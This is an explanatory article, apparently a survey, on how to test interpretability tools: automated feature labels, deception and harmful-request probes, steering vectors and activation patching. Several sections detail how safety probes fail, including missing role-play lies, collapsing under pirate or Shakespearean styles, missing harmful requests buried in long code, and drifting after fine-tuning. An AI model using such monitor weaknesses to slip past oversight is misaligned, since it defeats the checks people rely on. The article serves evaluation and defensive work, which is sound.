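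The result casts doubt on earlier claims that automated labels are about as good as a human expert's. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released labels for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and reported that they were similar in quality to a human expert's on automated metrics. If those metrics favor short, broad labels, automated labels can score as well as an expert's without reflecting the same understanding of the neurons.

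### High scores from untrained networks

A score can also be high when the label is right but the feature reflects nothing the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested for this with null models. They worked with Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

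- the ordinary trained model
- a model with random weights, drawn to have the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place (an embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token at the model's input)
- the model as it stood before any training
- a control in which the trained model received fresh random numbers for every token, so that no word had the same embedding twice

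The researchers trained SAEs on the activations of each version, sampled 100 features from every SAE, and ran a pipeline like Delphi's to label and score them. In the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, and only the control fell to near chance. In the smallest model, the randomized versions scored lower than the trained one, and Anthropic researchers had earlier found a clear gap between trained and random single-layer networks. The gap narrows with size, which is a problem because people mostly want to apply the method to large models.

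These labels are probably accurate. Even in a random network, a word has the same embedding each time it appears, so the activations carry information about which word it is. An SAE can find a feature that fires on one word, the explainer can name the word, and the scorer can predict the feature's activations almost perfectly. The mistake is to infer from a high score that the model learned a concept. In the terms of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, this is a mismatch between the measurement and the claim.

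Heap and colleagues found a simple measure that does separate the two kinds of network. For each feature they computed the share p of its total activation that falls on each distinct token t, and then the entropy of those shares:

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that spreads its activation evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, while in the randomized models it stayed low. High entropy alone can't identify an abstract concept, since the control had high entropy too. But a user can learn much more from entropy and the score together than from the score alone.

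The study leaves open that features from trained models are meaningful, and Heap and colleagues think some clearly come from learned computation. The study's result may also depend on language. They cite work on models that play chess, where SAEs recovered far more structure from trained networks than from random ones. A word such as "serendipitous" is rare and has its own meaning, so even a random network gets neat categories from text, whereas a useful chess idea, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

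### Texts that should activate a feature and do not

A dashboard can't show the texts on which a feature should fire but doesn't, and those are the ones a safety reviewer most needs to know about. If a feature for harmful requests fires on only some of them, its dashboard may look just like that of a feature that fires on all of them.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often features fail to fire on texts similar to those that activate them. For each feature, they collected 15 activating snippets and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires. The prompt contained the snippets but not the feature's label, so a bad label couldn't lower the score.

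They sampled 10,000 features from a dictionary of about a million for Gemma 2 2B. After they had removed features that fired too rarely or did not fire reliably on shortened snippets, 2,061 remained. Most of these did well. But of the 1,347 features with an autointerpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. That makes about 6% and just under 2%. (Parkhamchuk and Payne cite this study for the claim that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity, which its figures don't support.)

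GPT-4.1-mini may have written unsuitable texts, so Tian and colleagues had people compare texts with a feature's activating snippets without knowing where each text came from. Sixty-two of the texts were new and had failed to activate their feature. The judges rated 79% of these indistinguishable from the snippets, compared with 83% of real activating texts, and found only one of the 62 unrelated.

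Ten texts per feature is a small sample. A feature that would fire on 80% of similar texts has about a 3% chance of firing on five or fewer out of ten, so some of the 82 may have scored that low by chance, though chance can't account for the 23. The filtering probably made the labels look better than they are, because it removed 79% of the sample and, as the researchers point out, may have favored simple features.

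Feature absorption is a known cause of part of the problem. SAE training penalizes the use of many features at once, so when a specific feature such as "algebra" fires, the general "math" feature may not fire, even though algebra is math. A larger dictionary has more specific features that can keep general ones from firing. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. This is a problem because builders enlarge dictionaries to capture more concepts and reduce reconstruction error.

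### Scores that change with the sample

Someone who labels a whole dictionary may keep only the features with the best scores. This makes sense only if the same features would score best in a second run. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested this with two models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. They changed one part of the pipeline at a time (the corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer, or the wording of the label) and rescored about 250 features each time.

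To summarize the results, they used the intraclass correlation:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance in scores across features, and σ²_within is the variance in the same feature's score across runs. A value near 1 means a feature's score reflects a stable property of the feature, while a value near 0 means its place in the ranking is mostly luck. Statisticians commonly treat anything below 0.5 as poor. The table gives the values for Delphi's two main scores.

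| What changed between runs | Detection, Pythia-160M | Detection, Apertus-8B | Fuzzing, Pythia-160M | Fuzzing, Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Draw of examples | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Detection scores are stable when the explainer or wording changes, but neither score is stable when the examples are redrawn. The draw is arbitrary, and few users would think to repeat it. When the researchers drew new examples, the ten features with the highest detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict, which is 0.4 features on average for two random lists of ten drawn from 250.

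Averages hide this instability. Across four corpora, the mean detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, so a user who watched only the mean would have seen nothing wrong. Comparing the labels wouldn't have helped either, because their meanings stayed similar while the scores moved. The instability also affects people who build SAEs, because the draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia-160M and the type of SAE for less than 7%.

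The lowest ICC values may overstate the instability. A feature that fires on legal text should score differently on computer code, as van der Ben and colleagues accept, though they found similar trouble between two general collections of web text. An ICC is also low when the features are all about equally good, because there is then little variance between them. And each corpus had only 320,000 tokens (10,000 sequences of 32), against the 10 million in Delphi's published recipe, so many features would have had few activating examples and chance would have affected the scores more. Rerunning the test at Delphi's usual scale would show how much of the instability remains.

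Features can also change with the amount of training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens had a close match in the 500-million-token version, as did 29% of those learned from 50 million. Yet the SAEs trained on less data reconstructed the model's activations nearly as well, and their autointerpretability scores were sometimes higher.

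When the same researchers chose training activations for variety instead of at random, the autointerpretability score rose in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction was generally worse. Tuning an SAE to maximize the score could therefore make it less faithful. The matching figures need careful interpretation, because other researchers have found that SAEs trained on identical data from different random starting points also learn substantially different features, so a perfect match could not be expected. Still, a label describes a feature in one particular dictionary, and someone who retrains the SAE may not find that feature again.

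### What experts made of a whole dictionary

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, looked at all 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for Gemma-2-9B. DECODE is a program that helps experts diagnose problems with features. For each feature, it shows 20 activating snippets, labels from three explainers, and three scores for each label. The expert then decides whether the feature is well explained. If it isn't, the expert can attribute the problem to the explainers or to the SAE. The explainers may have missed a pattern of spelling or context. The SAE may have produced a "noisy" feature, whose snippets have nothing in common, or split one concept arbitrarily between two features.

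Three researchers with one to three years' experience in interpretability each spent about two hours judging the features. They rated 45% to 51% of them well explained and 43% to 46% noisy. If they are right, the SAE caused most of the failures, and a better explainer would not fix them.

Arbitrary division was rare, but a dashboard for a single feature can't reveal it. In one pair, one feature fired on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", while the other fired on "state". Each label was accurate when read alone. The expert had to compare the two to see that the "sta" feature seemed to cover every such word except "state".

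Kim and colleagues also applied a rule that used only numbers, mainly the scores, as an unattended pipeline might. On a reference set of 233 features, the rule classified 58% of the noisy features as well-explained and only 10% as noisy. The experts correctly identified between 67% and 87% of the noisy features.

This is the most direct evidence that filtering by score lets bad features through, but three details weaken it. One of the researchers built the reference set with Claude Opus 4.8, so it reflects that person's judgment rather than an independent truth. The set contains only features that the experts had labeled by hand, many of which DECODE had chosen because they were hard to classify. The rule was also lenient, accepting an average score of 0.35 on scales where guessing gets 0.5. A stricter cut-off would presumably have passed fewer noisy features but also rejected more good ones.

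The 45–51% estimate is also uncertain. Each expert assigned only 85 to 106 features to a final category by hand, and a classifier trained on those choices categorized the rest. Kim and colleagues measured quality with macro-F1, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the reference set and weights every category equally, however rare. The experts' hand-assigned categories scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29. With the two combined, each expert scored between 0.37 and 0.41, barely above the rule's 0.36. The experts were also stricter than the reference set, rejecting at least a quarter of the features it counted as well explained. "Roughly half" is a fair summary of the three experts' judgments, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the error rate of Gemma's labels.

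For one of the experts, labels also got in the way of judgment. This expert usually read the phrases on which the explainers agreed before looking at the snippets. For one feature the phrase was "missing". The expert found few matches for that idea in the snippets and marked the explanation as inadequate, but later noticed that the pattern was there in other words, such as "citation omitted", and reversed the decision. The same thing happened with two more features. The other two experts formed their own idea from the snippets first and made no such reversals. This is weak evidence because it comes from one person and three features, but most dashboards put the label at the top of the page, where users will probably read it first.

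### Labels as hypotheses, and neurons in place of features

Defenders of auto-generated labels can reply that the people who make them don't claim they are facts. As Ronge and colleagues note, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) suggested treating automated interpretations only as hypotheses about what a feature might represent. Durmus and colleagues also tested their hypotheses by turning features up and down to see whether the model's output changed as the labels implied.

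This is a good defense of the researchers, but it doesn't help users who leave out the test.

Others would give up the SAE altogether. If most failures come from the dictionary, as Kim and colleagues' experts believed, users might do better to read the model's own neurons, which researchers had largely set aside as polysemantic (responding to several unrelated things). Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reported that neurons in a model's feed-forward blocks are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and built a method for tracing circuits on them. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, instead assumed that polysemantic neurons are widespread and that a single pass by an explainer can't describe them. The two positions are compatible, since a small set of neurons could account for an output even if each of them also responded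 to unrelated things.

The dispute became public on October 15, 2026, when Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published an essay called "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". Cammarata had helped establish the view that neurons mix concepts arbitrarily, and he now argued that researchers had misread the evidence. For example, a well-known neuron in an image model fires for animal faces and the fronts of cars. He thinks it detects pointed shapes, because it also fires for pool tables but not for a snail's shell.

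Cammarata's estimates come from two audits. In 2023, his project at OpenAI had interpreted 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. For Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, he counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron (its "poles") separately. He estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main job and about 7% have two related ones, with 2% to 4% still unexplained, as IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reported. Cammarata calls the Qwen audit preliminary, and a technical companion paper was still to come.

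Critics mainly dispute what counts as one meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. One language neuron responds to "iy", then to "diy", then to "do it yourself". Cammarata describes this as a single idea that has grown offshoots, but labeling the neuron raises the coffee and coffin problem again. "Do it yourself" would be a sensible label, but it wouldn't show that the neuron also fires on "iy", which appears in other words.

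The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, called the essay good work but pointed out that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable, because they come from different models and the earlier one also depended on much weaker explainers. Hindustan Times reported Nanda's concern that, although it may be possible to understand some of what a neuron does, it is hard to guarantee a complete picture, because a harmless-looking neuron could do something else in combination with others.

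Even if Cammarata is right, moving to neurons would remove only the failures that come from training an SAE, such as noisy features and features that vanish when someone retrains it. Explainers could still write labels that are too broad, and the same scorers, which rate "so far" above a fuller description, would still grade them.

### Checks a dashboard could carry by default

Users could run most of the tests above, but few will. The site or package that hosts the labels could run each test once and show the result where every user sees it. Cost limits which tests a host can run. Parkhamchuk and Payne spent $0.39 to $1.70 per feature when an AI agent investigated features individually, and at that rate a dictionary of 16,384 features would cost about $6,400 to $28,000. The checks below are cheaper, and most reuse data the pipeline already has.

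| Default check | What it would reveal | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all tokens on which the feature fires | The "climate change" feature that fires on 97% of tokens | None beyond the original run |
| Entropy over tokens | Features that only track a single word | None beyond the original run |
| Sensitivity on ten new texts | Features that miss much of what their label promises | One request to a small model per feature |
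| Score on near-miss texts | "Coff" in "coffin", or a photographer's "exposure" | A few more requests per feature |
| Range of scores over several draws | High scores that came from a lucky sample | Several times the original scoring cost |
| Features with the most similar directions | Pairs such as "sta" and "state" | One comparison of the dictionary with itself |
| Typical score on a randomized copy of the model | Scores that the text alone would produce | One extra SAE per dictionary |

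Replacing random false cases with near-miss texts would probably help the most, because the random ones let crude labels pass. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent used sentences about music videos to test whether the word "video" was enough to activate a feature that responds to recorded evidence. If a feature's false cases included sentences like these, the label "video" would score lower than a more careful one. A language model can easily write near misses, though someone would have to check that they are near misses.

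The entropy figure would need a note explaining that a feature tracking a single word may be exactly what a user wants. The randomized copy takes the most computation of the checks, but Heap and colleagues recommend it as a routine baseline, and a host has to build it only once for each dictionary. It tests the dictionary as a whole, so it can't show whether any single feature is sound.

A dashboard's layout is easy to change. A page could show the snippets first and reveal the label when the reader asks for it, as Kim and colleagues recommend after watching an expert anchor on the label. When two or three explainers disagree, the page could also show their labels together, as Neuronpedia's page for the "dashboard" feature already does.

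A program that downloads only the label gets none of this information. For the nightly job at the chatbot company to use it, the host would have to include the sensitivity and the range of scores in the label's record, and the engineer would have to write a rule for handling bad values. Without that rule, the job would still put the conversation about toxic gas in the folder labeled "cooking", with a low number attached.

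## Tests of probes and steering vectors

The chatbot company could stop using feature labels and instead train a probe on conversations that its reviewers have already judged dangerous or harmless. This avoids the naming problem, since the engineer decides in advance what the probe should detect. Errors are also easier to count, because anyone with labeled conversations can check the probe's answers against the labels. But a good result depends on several choices that usually come preset in a packaged probe.

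### Four choices inside a packaged probe

Builders of deception probes usually get labeled examples by running the same model both with instructions to be honest and with instructions to lie. They assume that the two sets of activations differ only in honesty, but Kumar (2026) points out in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* that the instructions may also change the style of the answers, and that training will use any difference that separates the two sets.

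The builder also picks a layer, often in the middle of the network or the one that scores best on held-out examples. This assumes that the best layer on one kind of text will be a good layer on others. Kumar estimated the best layer for deception probes in several sizes of Google's Gemma 3. In the largest, which has 62 layers, the estimate was layer 26, with a 95% interval from layer 9 to layer 61. Many layers evidently do about equally well on text like the training data, so scores on such text help little in choosing a layer.

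A text has many tokens, each with its own activations, so the builder needs a rule for combining them into one score, which is called pooling. Some builders use only the last token. Others average over all n tokens:

f(S) = (1/n) Σ w·x_j

Here x_j is the activation at token j and w is the direction learned in training. Averaging the token scores works if the signal is spread through the text, but it can hide a short signal in a long text. If 20 tokens of a harmful request score +5 each and 100,000 tokens of pasted computer code score −1 each, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for the code alone.

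Finally, the probe needs a threshold τ, and it fires when its score, converted to a probability, is above τ. Builders choose τ on validation examples and assume that real traffic will resemble them. Researchers often avoid this choice by reporting the AUROC, which is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC measures how well a probe ranks examples, but a user who sets a threshold also needs to know how many false alarms it will cause.

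### Probes on random networks

A probe can be accurate even if the model has learned nothing about the property being probed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this with BERT, an early language model from Google. The researchers ran 1,000 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged the activations for each sentence, and trained a linear probe at every layer to tell positive reviews from negative ones. At every layer the probes did much better than guessing. The researchers then repeated the experiment on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. At no layer did the trained model's probes beat those from the random copies by a statistically significant margin, although the later layers came closer.

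The words alone are probably enough for the probe to succeed, as with the labels that scored well on untrained networks, since a probe can separate "wonderful" from "terrible" even if the network has had no training.

Some other findings held up under the same test. Probes for parts of speech still beat the random copies in BERT's middle layers, though by much less than they beat a crude baseline. The researchers also trained probes on a small Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers lowered this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly, so the trained model was clearly ahead by the final layers.

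A randomization test rules out claims that a network worked something out when the information was already in its input. A probe that fails the test can still be a good detector. A company that only wants to sort film reviews can use one, but it should ask whether it needs a neural network's activations at all. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared probes for harmful prompts with a classifier that only counted words and short phrases. The probes were more than 98% accurate on prompts like those in training. The word counter scored between 84% and 100%, and above 95% on most combinations of datasets.

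According to Barez and colleagues, researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to catalog what neural networks represent, such as syntactic categories and sentence length. Some of them then asked whether a powerful probe could be memorizing the answers, and devised control tasks, in which every word gets an arbitrary label and the same kind of probe has to predict it. A probe that does well on the arbitrary labels can memorize, so its success on the real ones is less informative. Running a probe on a random network is a separate check, which tests whether the model's training contributed anything.

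Neither check shows whether the model uses the information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work from 2021 in which probes detected properties that a network had inherited from its word embeddings but did not use. Amnesic probing addresses this by erasing the property from the activations and checking whether the model's behavior changes. Whether the model uses the property may not matter for a monitor, which can detect a behavior without measuring its cause. It matters a great deal if someone treats the probe as evidence about the model's reasoning, or uses its direction as a steering vector to control behavior.

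SAE features were supposed to give a probe fewer accidental patterns to exploit than raw activations do. Google DeepMind reported disappointing results, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites two further studies, both from 2025, in which SAEs often failed to generalize. A packaged SAE probe should therefore come with results for a plain linear probe and a word counter on the same data.

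### Unfamiliar text

Wang and colleagues tested their probes on prompts from new sources. Using seven open models from three families, they trained each probe on one collection of harmful prompts and one of everyday instructions. The probes caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful prompts in two other collections, HarmBench and AdvBench. On an unfamiliar collection of harmless prompts, they were right 79% to 95% of the time.

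The probes failed mostly by classifying new harmful material as harmless. A user would see few alarms and might conclude that there was little to catch.

To find out what the probes had learned to detect, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones with the same structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o then paraphrased some of these to remove the typical phrasing, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

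This is a harsh test because a classifier trained on one source of harmful prompts and one source of harmless ones can succeed just by telling the sources apart. Mixing several sources would make that harder, but an engineer who downloads two public datasets and accepts a package's defaults will build much the same probe as Wang and colleagues did.

Kumar ran similar tests on three kinds of deception: false answers to factual questions, lies told in character during role-play, and statements that contradict the model's own estimated belief. In the largest Gemma 3 model (27 billion parameters), every probe had an AUROC of 1.00 on the kind it was trained on. The probe for factual lies scored 0.46 on role-play and 0.15 on contradicted beliefs. The 0.15 is much worse than guessing, because the probe ranked an honest answer above a deceptive one 85% of the time. Choosing a better layer for the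 new data hardly helped. The best transfer was in a smaller model, where the role-play probe scored 0.87 and 0.85 on the other two kinds.

Kumar also asked the models to answer in eight styles, including pirate, Shakespearean, slang and formal academic. On the largest model, the score of a probe trained on plain answers fell from 0.99 to an average of 0.49. Kumar blames the narrow training data, because a new probe trained on plain answers and four of the styles averaged 0.98 on the other four.

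The choice of layer may also have contributed to the failure. The first experiment used layer 27 and the second used layer 34, where a probe with no training on styles already averaged about 0.92. Most of the recovery therefore came before the extra training data, and the change of layer is the obvious explanation. It may not be the only one, since a smaller model's scores also rose between the two experiments, from 0.76 to about 0.91. Both layers gave nearly perfect scores on plain text, so a user who looked only at those scores could not have known which layer would fail.

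It is also unclear what Kumar's probes detect. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model had been told to lie but gave the correct answer anyway, and the probes scored these examples as highly as successful lies. They may therefore be detecting the instruction, or perhaps an intention to deceive, rather than a false statement. Kumar leaves open whether the results extend to models that deceive without being told to, where there is no instruction to detect.

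In *Rift* (2026), a study of deception probes, a probe trained only on English lies had an average AUROC of 1.00 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Transfer between prompt formats within a model family averaged 0.87, and transfer between families was more fragile. Some of both kinds of transfer apparently depended on the structure of the prompts. A probe that works across languages may still fail on text written in pirate speak, so users have to test each kind of robustness separately.

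### Testing a probe for Gemini before release

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind report doing this kind of testing before deployment. Their probes were meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The team listed the ways real traffic might differ from their training data and built a test set for each. One contained conversations that turn malicious over several turns. Another hid short harmful requests in large amounts of code, and a matching set of harmless coding prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Experts also wrote harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The team deliberately kept long prompts out of the main training data, partly because training on them cost 22 times as much.

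The team set the threshold by minimizing a weighted sum of errors. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless security question. The validation examples were all short. The table gives test-set error rates for four probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, used as a classifier.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts |
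|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens only | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, best ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

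The simple linear probe with averaging, the design a beginner is most likely to use, missed almost every attack in a long prompt. It would have looked tolerable if tested only on short prompts. Using only the highest-scoring tokens fixed the misses but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts, because a text with hundreds of thousands of tokens nearly always contains a few that score high by accident. For further work, the team chose another design, which averages over a sliding window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average.

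Even the chosen probe missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not fully solve the problem. They got the lowest error by combining the probe with a language model, which decided only the roughly 8% of cases where the probe's score was intermediate. The uncertainty in that comparison of error rates is wide.

This is the best example in this section of testing in the right order. The team measured the probe's failures and redesigned it before the findings informed the probes that Google put into Gemini. The work required specialists, access to real traffic, and 100 training runs per design, each from a different random starting point. A downloaded probe comes without such testing unless its maker has published the same kind of table.

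### When the model changes

A tested probe can also become unreliable even if the traffic doesn't change, because companies keep modifying their models. They quantize them (store the numbers at lower precision to save money) and fine-tune them (train them further on new examples), usually without updating the probe.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested whether linear probes still work after a model is updated, using two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan trained probes for four tasks at six layers, froze them, and measured their AUROC again after up to twelve kinds of update. After quantization alone, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 0.8% to 3.3% of cases, depending on the method, and no probe fell below 0.70, Duan's limit for a usable probe. After fine-tuning, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, and about 14% fell below 0.70.

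| What the probe detects | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Median change in share caught at 1% false alarms | Cases with a big drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.85 | −0.09 | −7 points | 57% |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | −0.02 | −10 points | 36% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | −0.01 | −12 points | 21% |
| Unsafe requests versus harmless look-alikes | 0.99 | −0.01 | −3 points | 8% |

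These figures cover all the updates together. For harmful requests, the median AUROC barely changed, but the share caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by ten percentage points. A monitor has to work at low false-alarm rates, so a user who rechecks only the AUROC may miss most of the decline.

The percentages are less precise than 2,520 test cases would suggest, because many cases differ only in which subsample of the same examples Duan used for training. But a second study supports the same conclusion. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary probes on Qwen2.5-3B lost roughly 8 to 10 AUROC points after small fine-tuning updates, with no comparable drop from quantization alone. Its test prompts came from XSTest, which Duan also used for the look-alike task, where Duan's probes were most stable. Which probes are fragile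 may therefore depend on the model, so stable results on one model don't justify skipping a check for the same task on another.

The damage seems repairable. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was still there but in a slightly different direction. In a smaller test, a method that realigns the activations without new labels repaired all 111 cases that needed it. Whether this works on much larger models is an open question.

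### One million responses

A small error rate can be ruinous when the thing to detect is rare. Suppose a model produces 1,000,000 responses and 100 of them are deceptive. A probe catches 95% of the deceptive ones and raises a false alarm on 1% of the honest ones. Precision is the share of alarms that are right. If π is the share of responses that are deceptive, r the share of these that the probe catches, and f the false-alarm rate, then

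precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The probe catches 95 deceptive responses and also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones (1%). Its precision is 95 out of 10,094, or 0.9%. The table shows the effects of two ways the probe could then get worse.

| Situation | Deceptive responses caught | False alarms | Total alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 | 0.9% |
| False alarms rise to 3% | 95 | 29,997 | 30,092 | 0.3% |
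| Catch rate falls to 50% | 50 | 9,999 | 10,049 | 0.5% |

If the false alarm rate rises to 3%, reviewers have to read about 317 flagged responses to find one deceptive one, up from about 106. Somebody may notice that the number of alarms has tripled, but they could mistake the rise for an increase in deception. A drop in the catch rate is harder to see. If the probe misses half of the deceptive responses, the total number of alarms falls by only 45, which is less than ordinary daily variation.

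Published tests are often too small to rule out such problems. Kumar's test sets contained 400 examples, half of them honest, so a single false alarm is a rate of 0.5%. For half of the alarms in this example to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,500. Even with no false alarms, a tester would need more than 30,000 honest responses to be reasonably sure the rate was that low.

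A second check would greatly improve precision. If a language model reviewed all 10,094 flagged responses and kept 90% of the deceptive ones and 1% of the honest ones, about 86 deceptive and 100 honest responses would remain, a precision of 46%. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. The gain would be smaller if the same alarming words caused errors in both.

A probe with low precision is acceptable for ranking conversations for review, as long as reviewers have time to work through the list, but not for blocking accounts automatically.

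### Steering vectors

A probe gives a number that a user can compare with a label, but a steering vector changes the text a model writes, so a test has to measure whether the intended change happened on each input and what else changed. The evidence on steering vectors is thinner and comes mostly from Ronge and colleagues, who steered Llama 3.1 8B with SAE feature directions and reported examples, not success rates. Vectors made from contrasting prompts may behave differently.

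In this setup, a coefficient of 0 leaves the model unchanged, and a coefficient of 2 adds twice the feature's normal strength. With the coffee feature at 2, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Other features needed much higher coefficients, 10 for regret and 15 for hypothetical phrases. A feature for lists worked at 5 on one prompt, but the researchers used 15 on another.

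The strength of steering and its effect need not correspond closely, as tests of a feature for tennis show. Without steering, the model named baseball as its favorite sport. At a coefficient of 1, it switched to soccer and also mentioned basketball, but not tennis. At 2, it discussed tennis, then moved on to other sports. A user who tried only a coefficient of 1 would have concluded that the vector worked on sports in general, or that it didn't work at all.

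The layer mattered too. Steering in early layers tended to make the output chaotic, and steering in late layers had little effect.

Steering can have practical side effects. Ronge and colleagues suppressed a feature labeled as concerning exposure to hazards, using a coefficient of −10. Asked to continue a sentence about chemical experiments, the unsteered model advised wearing protective glasses, while the steered model advised pouring out chemicals properly and did not mention glasses. On a prompt about photography, the word "exposure" disappeared from the steered model's output, and the model wrote that both faster and slower shutter speeds make a picture blurry. The unsteered model had also made a mistake about shutter speeds, so with one output per setting, nobody can say how much of the error came from the vector.

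Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic measured side effects more systematically by steering 29 features and testing the model on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Scores didn't fall significantly for steering coefficients between −5 and 5, though they were best with no steering. Ronge and colleagues object that a feature with no influence on the model would also pass this test. A safe range is informative only if somebody has also shown that the vector has the intended effect within it.

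An average effect can also be misleading. Suppose a vector is meant to make a model refuse dangerous requests, and refusals rise from 100 to 140 out of 200. The model may have kept all its earlier refusals and added 40, or it may have added 70 and started answering 30 requests it used to refuse. The average effect is the same in both cases. To find those 30 requests, the user has to compare the results request by request. The user also has to run harmless requests to see whether the model now refuses them.

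### What to recheck after an update

Duan recommends retesting every probe after fine-tuning by default. Quantization alone seems to need only a quick check, at least on the small models in these studies. This check involves running the updated model on a fixed set of labeled texts and comparing the catch rate and false-alarm rate at the threshold in use with their values before the update, since the AUROC can stay steady while performance at that threshold drops.

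After fine-tuning the model, the user should repeat the tests for each expected shift, such as long prompts, new topics, unusual styles and harmless questions with alarming words. If the probe has become worse, the user can realign or retrain it, but must then set the threshold again because the scores may have changed. If the user switches to an entirely new model, they must start over, including choosing the layer. For a steering vector, the user should retest the layer and strength, and repeat the request-by-request comparison and the test of general ability.

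To tell whether a change in results came from the model or from the traffic, the user needs the old model's results on the same texts. A company that uses the model through another firm's service may lose access to the old version on the day of the update, so it has to save those results, and the activations they were computed from, in advance.

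## Tests of circuit tracing and of tools that put activations into words

People who want to know how a model reached an answer use circuit tracing, or have another model describe its activations in English. Both methods return something closer to an explanation than a probe's score or the effect of a steering vector. They are also harder to test, because nobody has a set of correct explanations to compare the results with.

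### Activation patching

Most work on circuits relies on activation patching, in which a researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another and observes the output. For example, a researcher might use it to study how a model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas.

1. The researcher runs the prompt about Dallas and saves every activation. The model answers "Austin".
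2. The researcher runs the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The model answers "Sacramento".
3. The researcher runs the Oakland prompt again but overwrites the activation at one layer and one token with the value saved from the Dallas run.
4. The researcher measures how far the answer has moved from "Sacramento" toward "Austin".

The usual yardstick is d, the model's raw score (its logit) for "Austin" minus its score for "Sacramento":

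effect = (d_patched − d_Oakland) / (d_Dallas − d_Oakland)

An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the answer, and 1 means it changed the answer completely. The researcher repeats the patch for each layer and token and calls the places with large effects the circuit.

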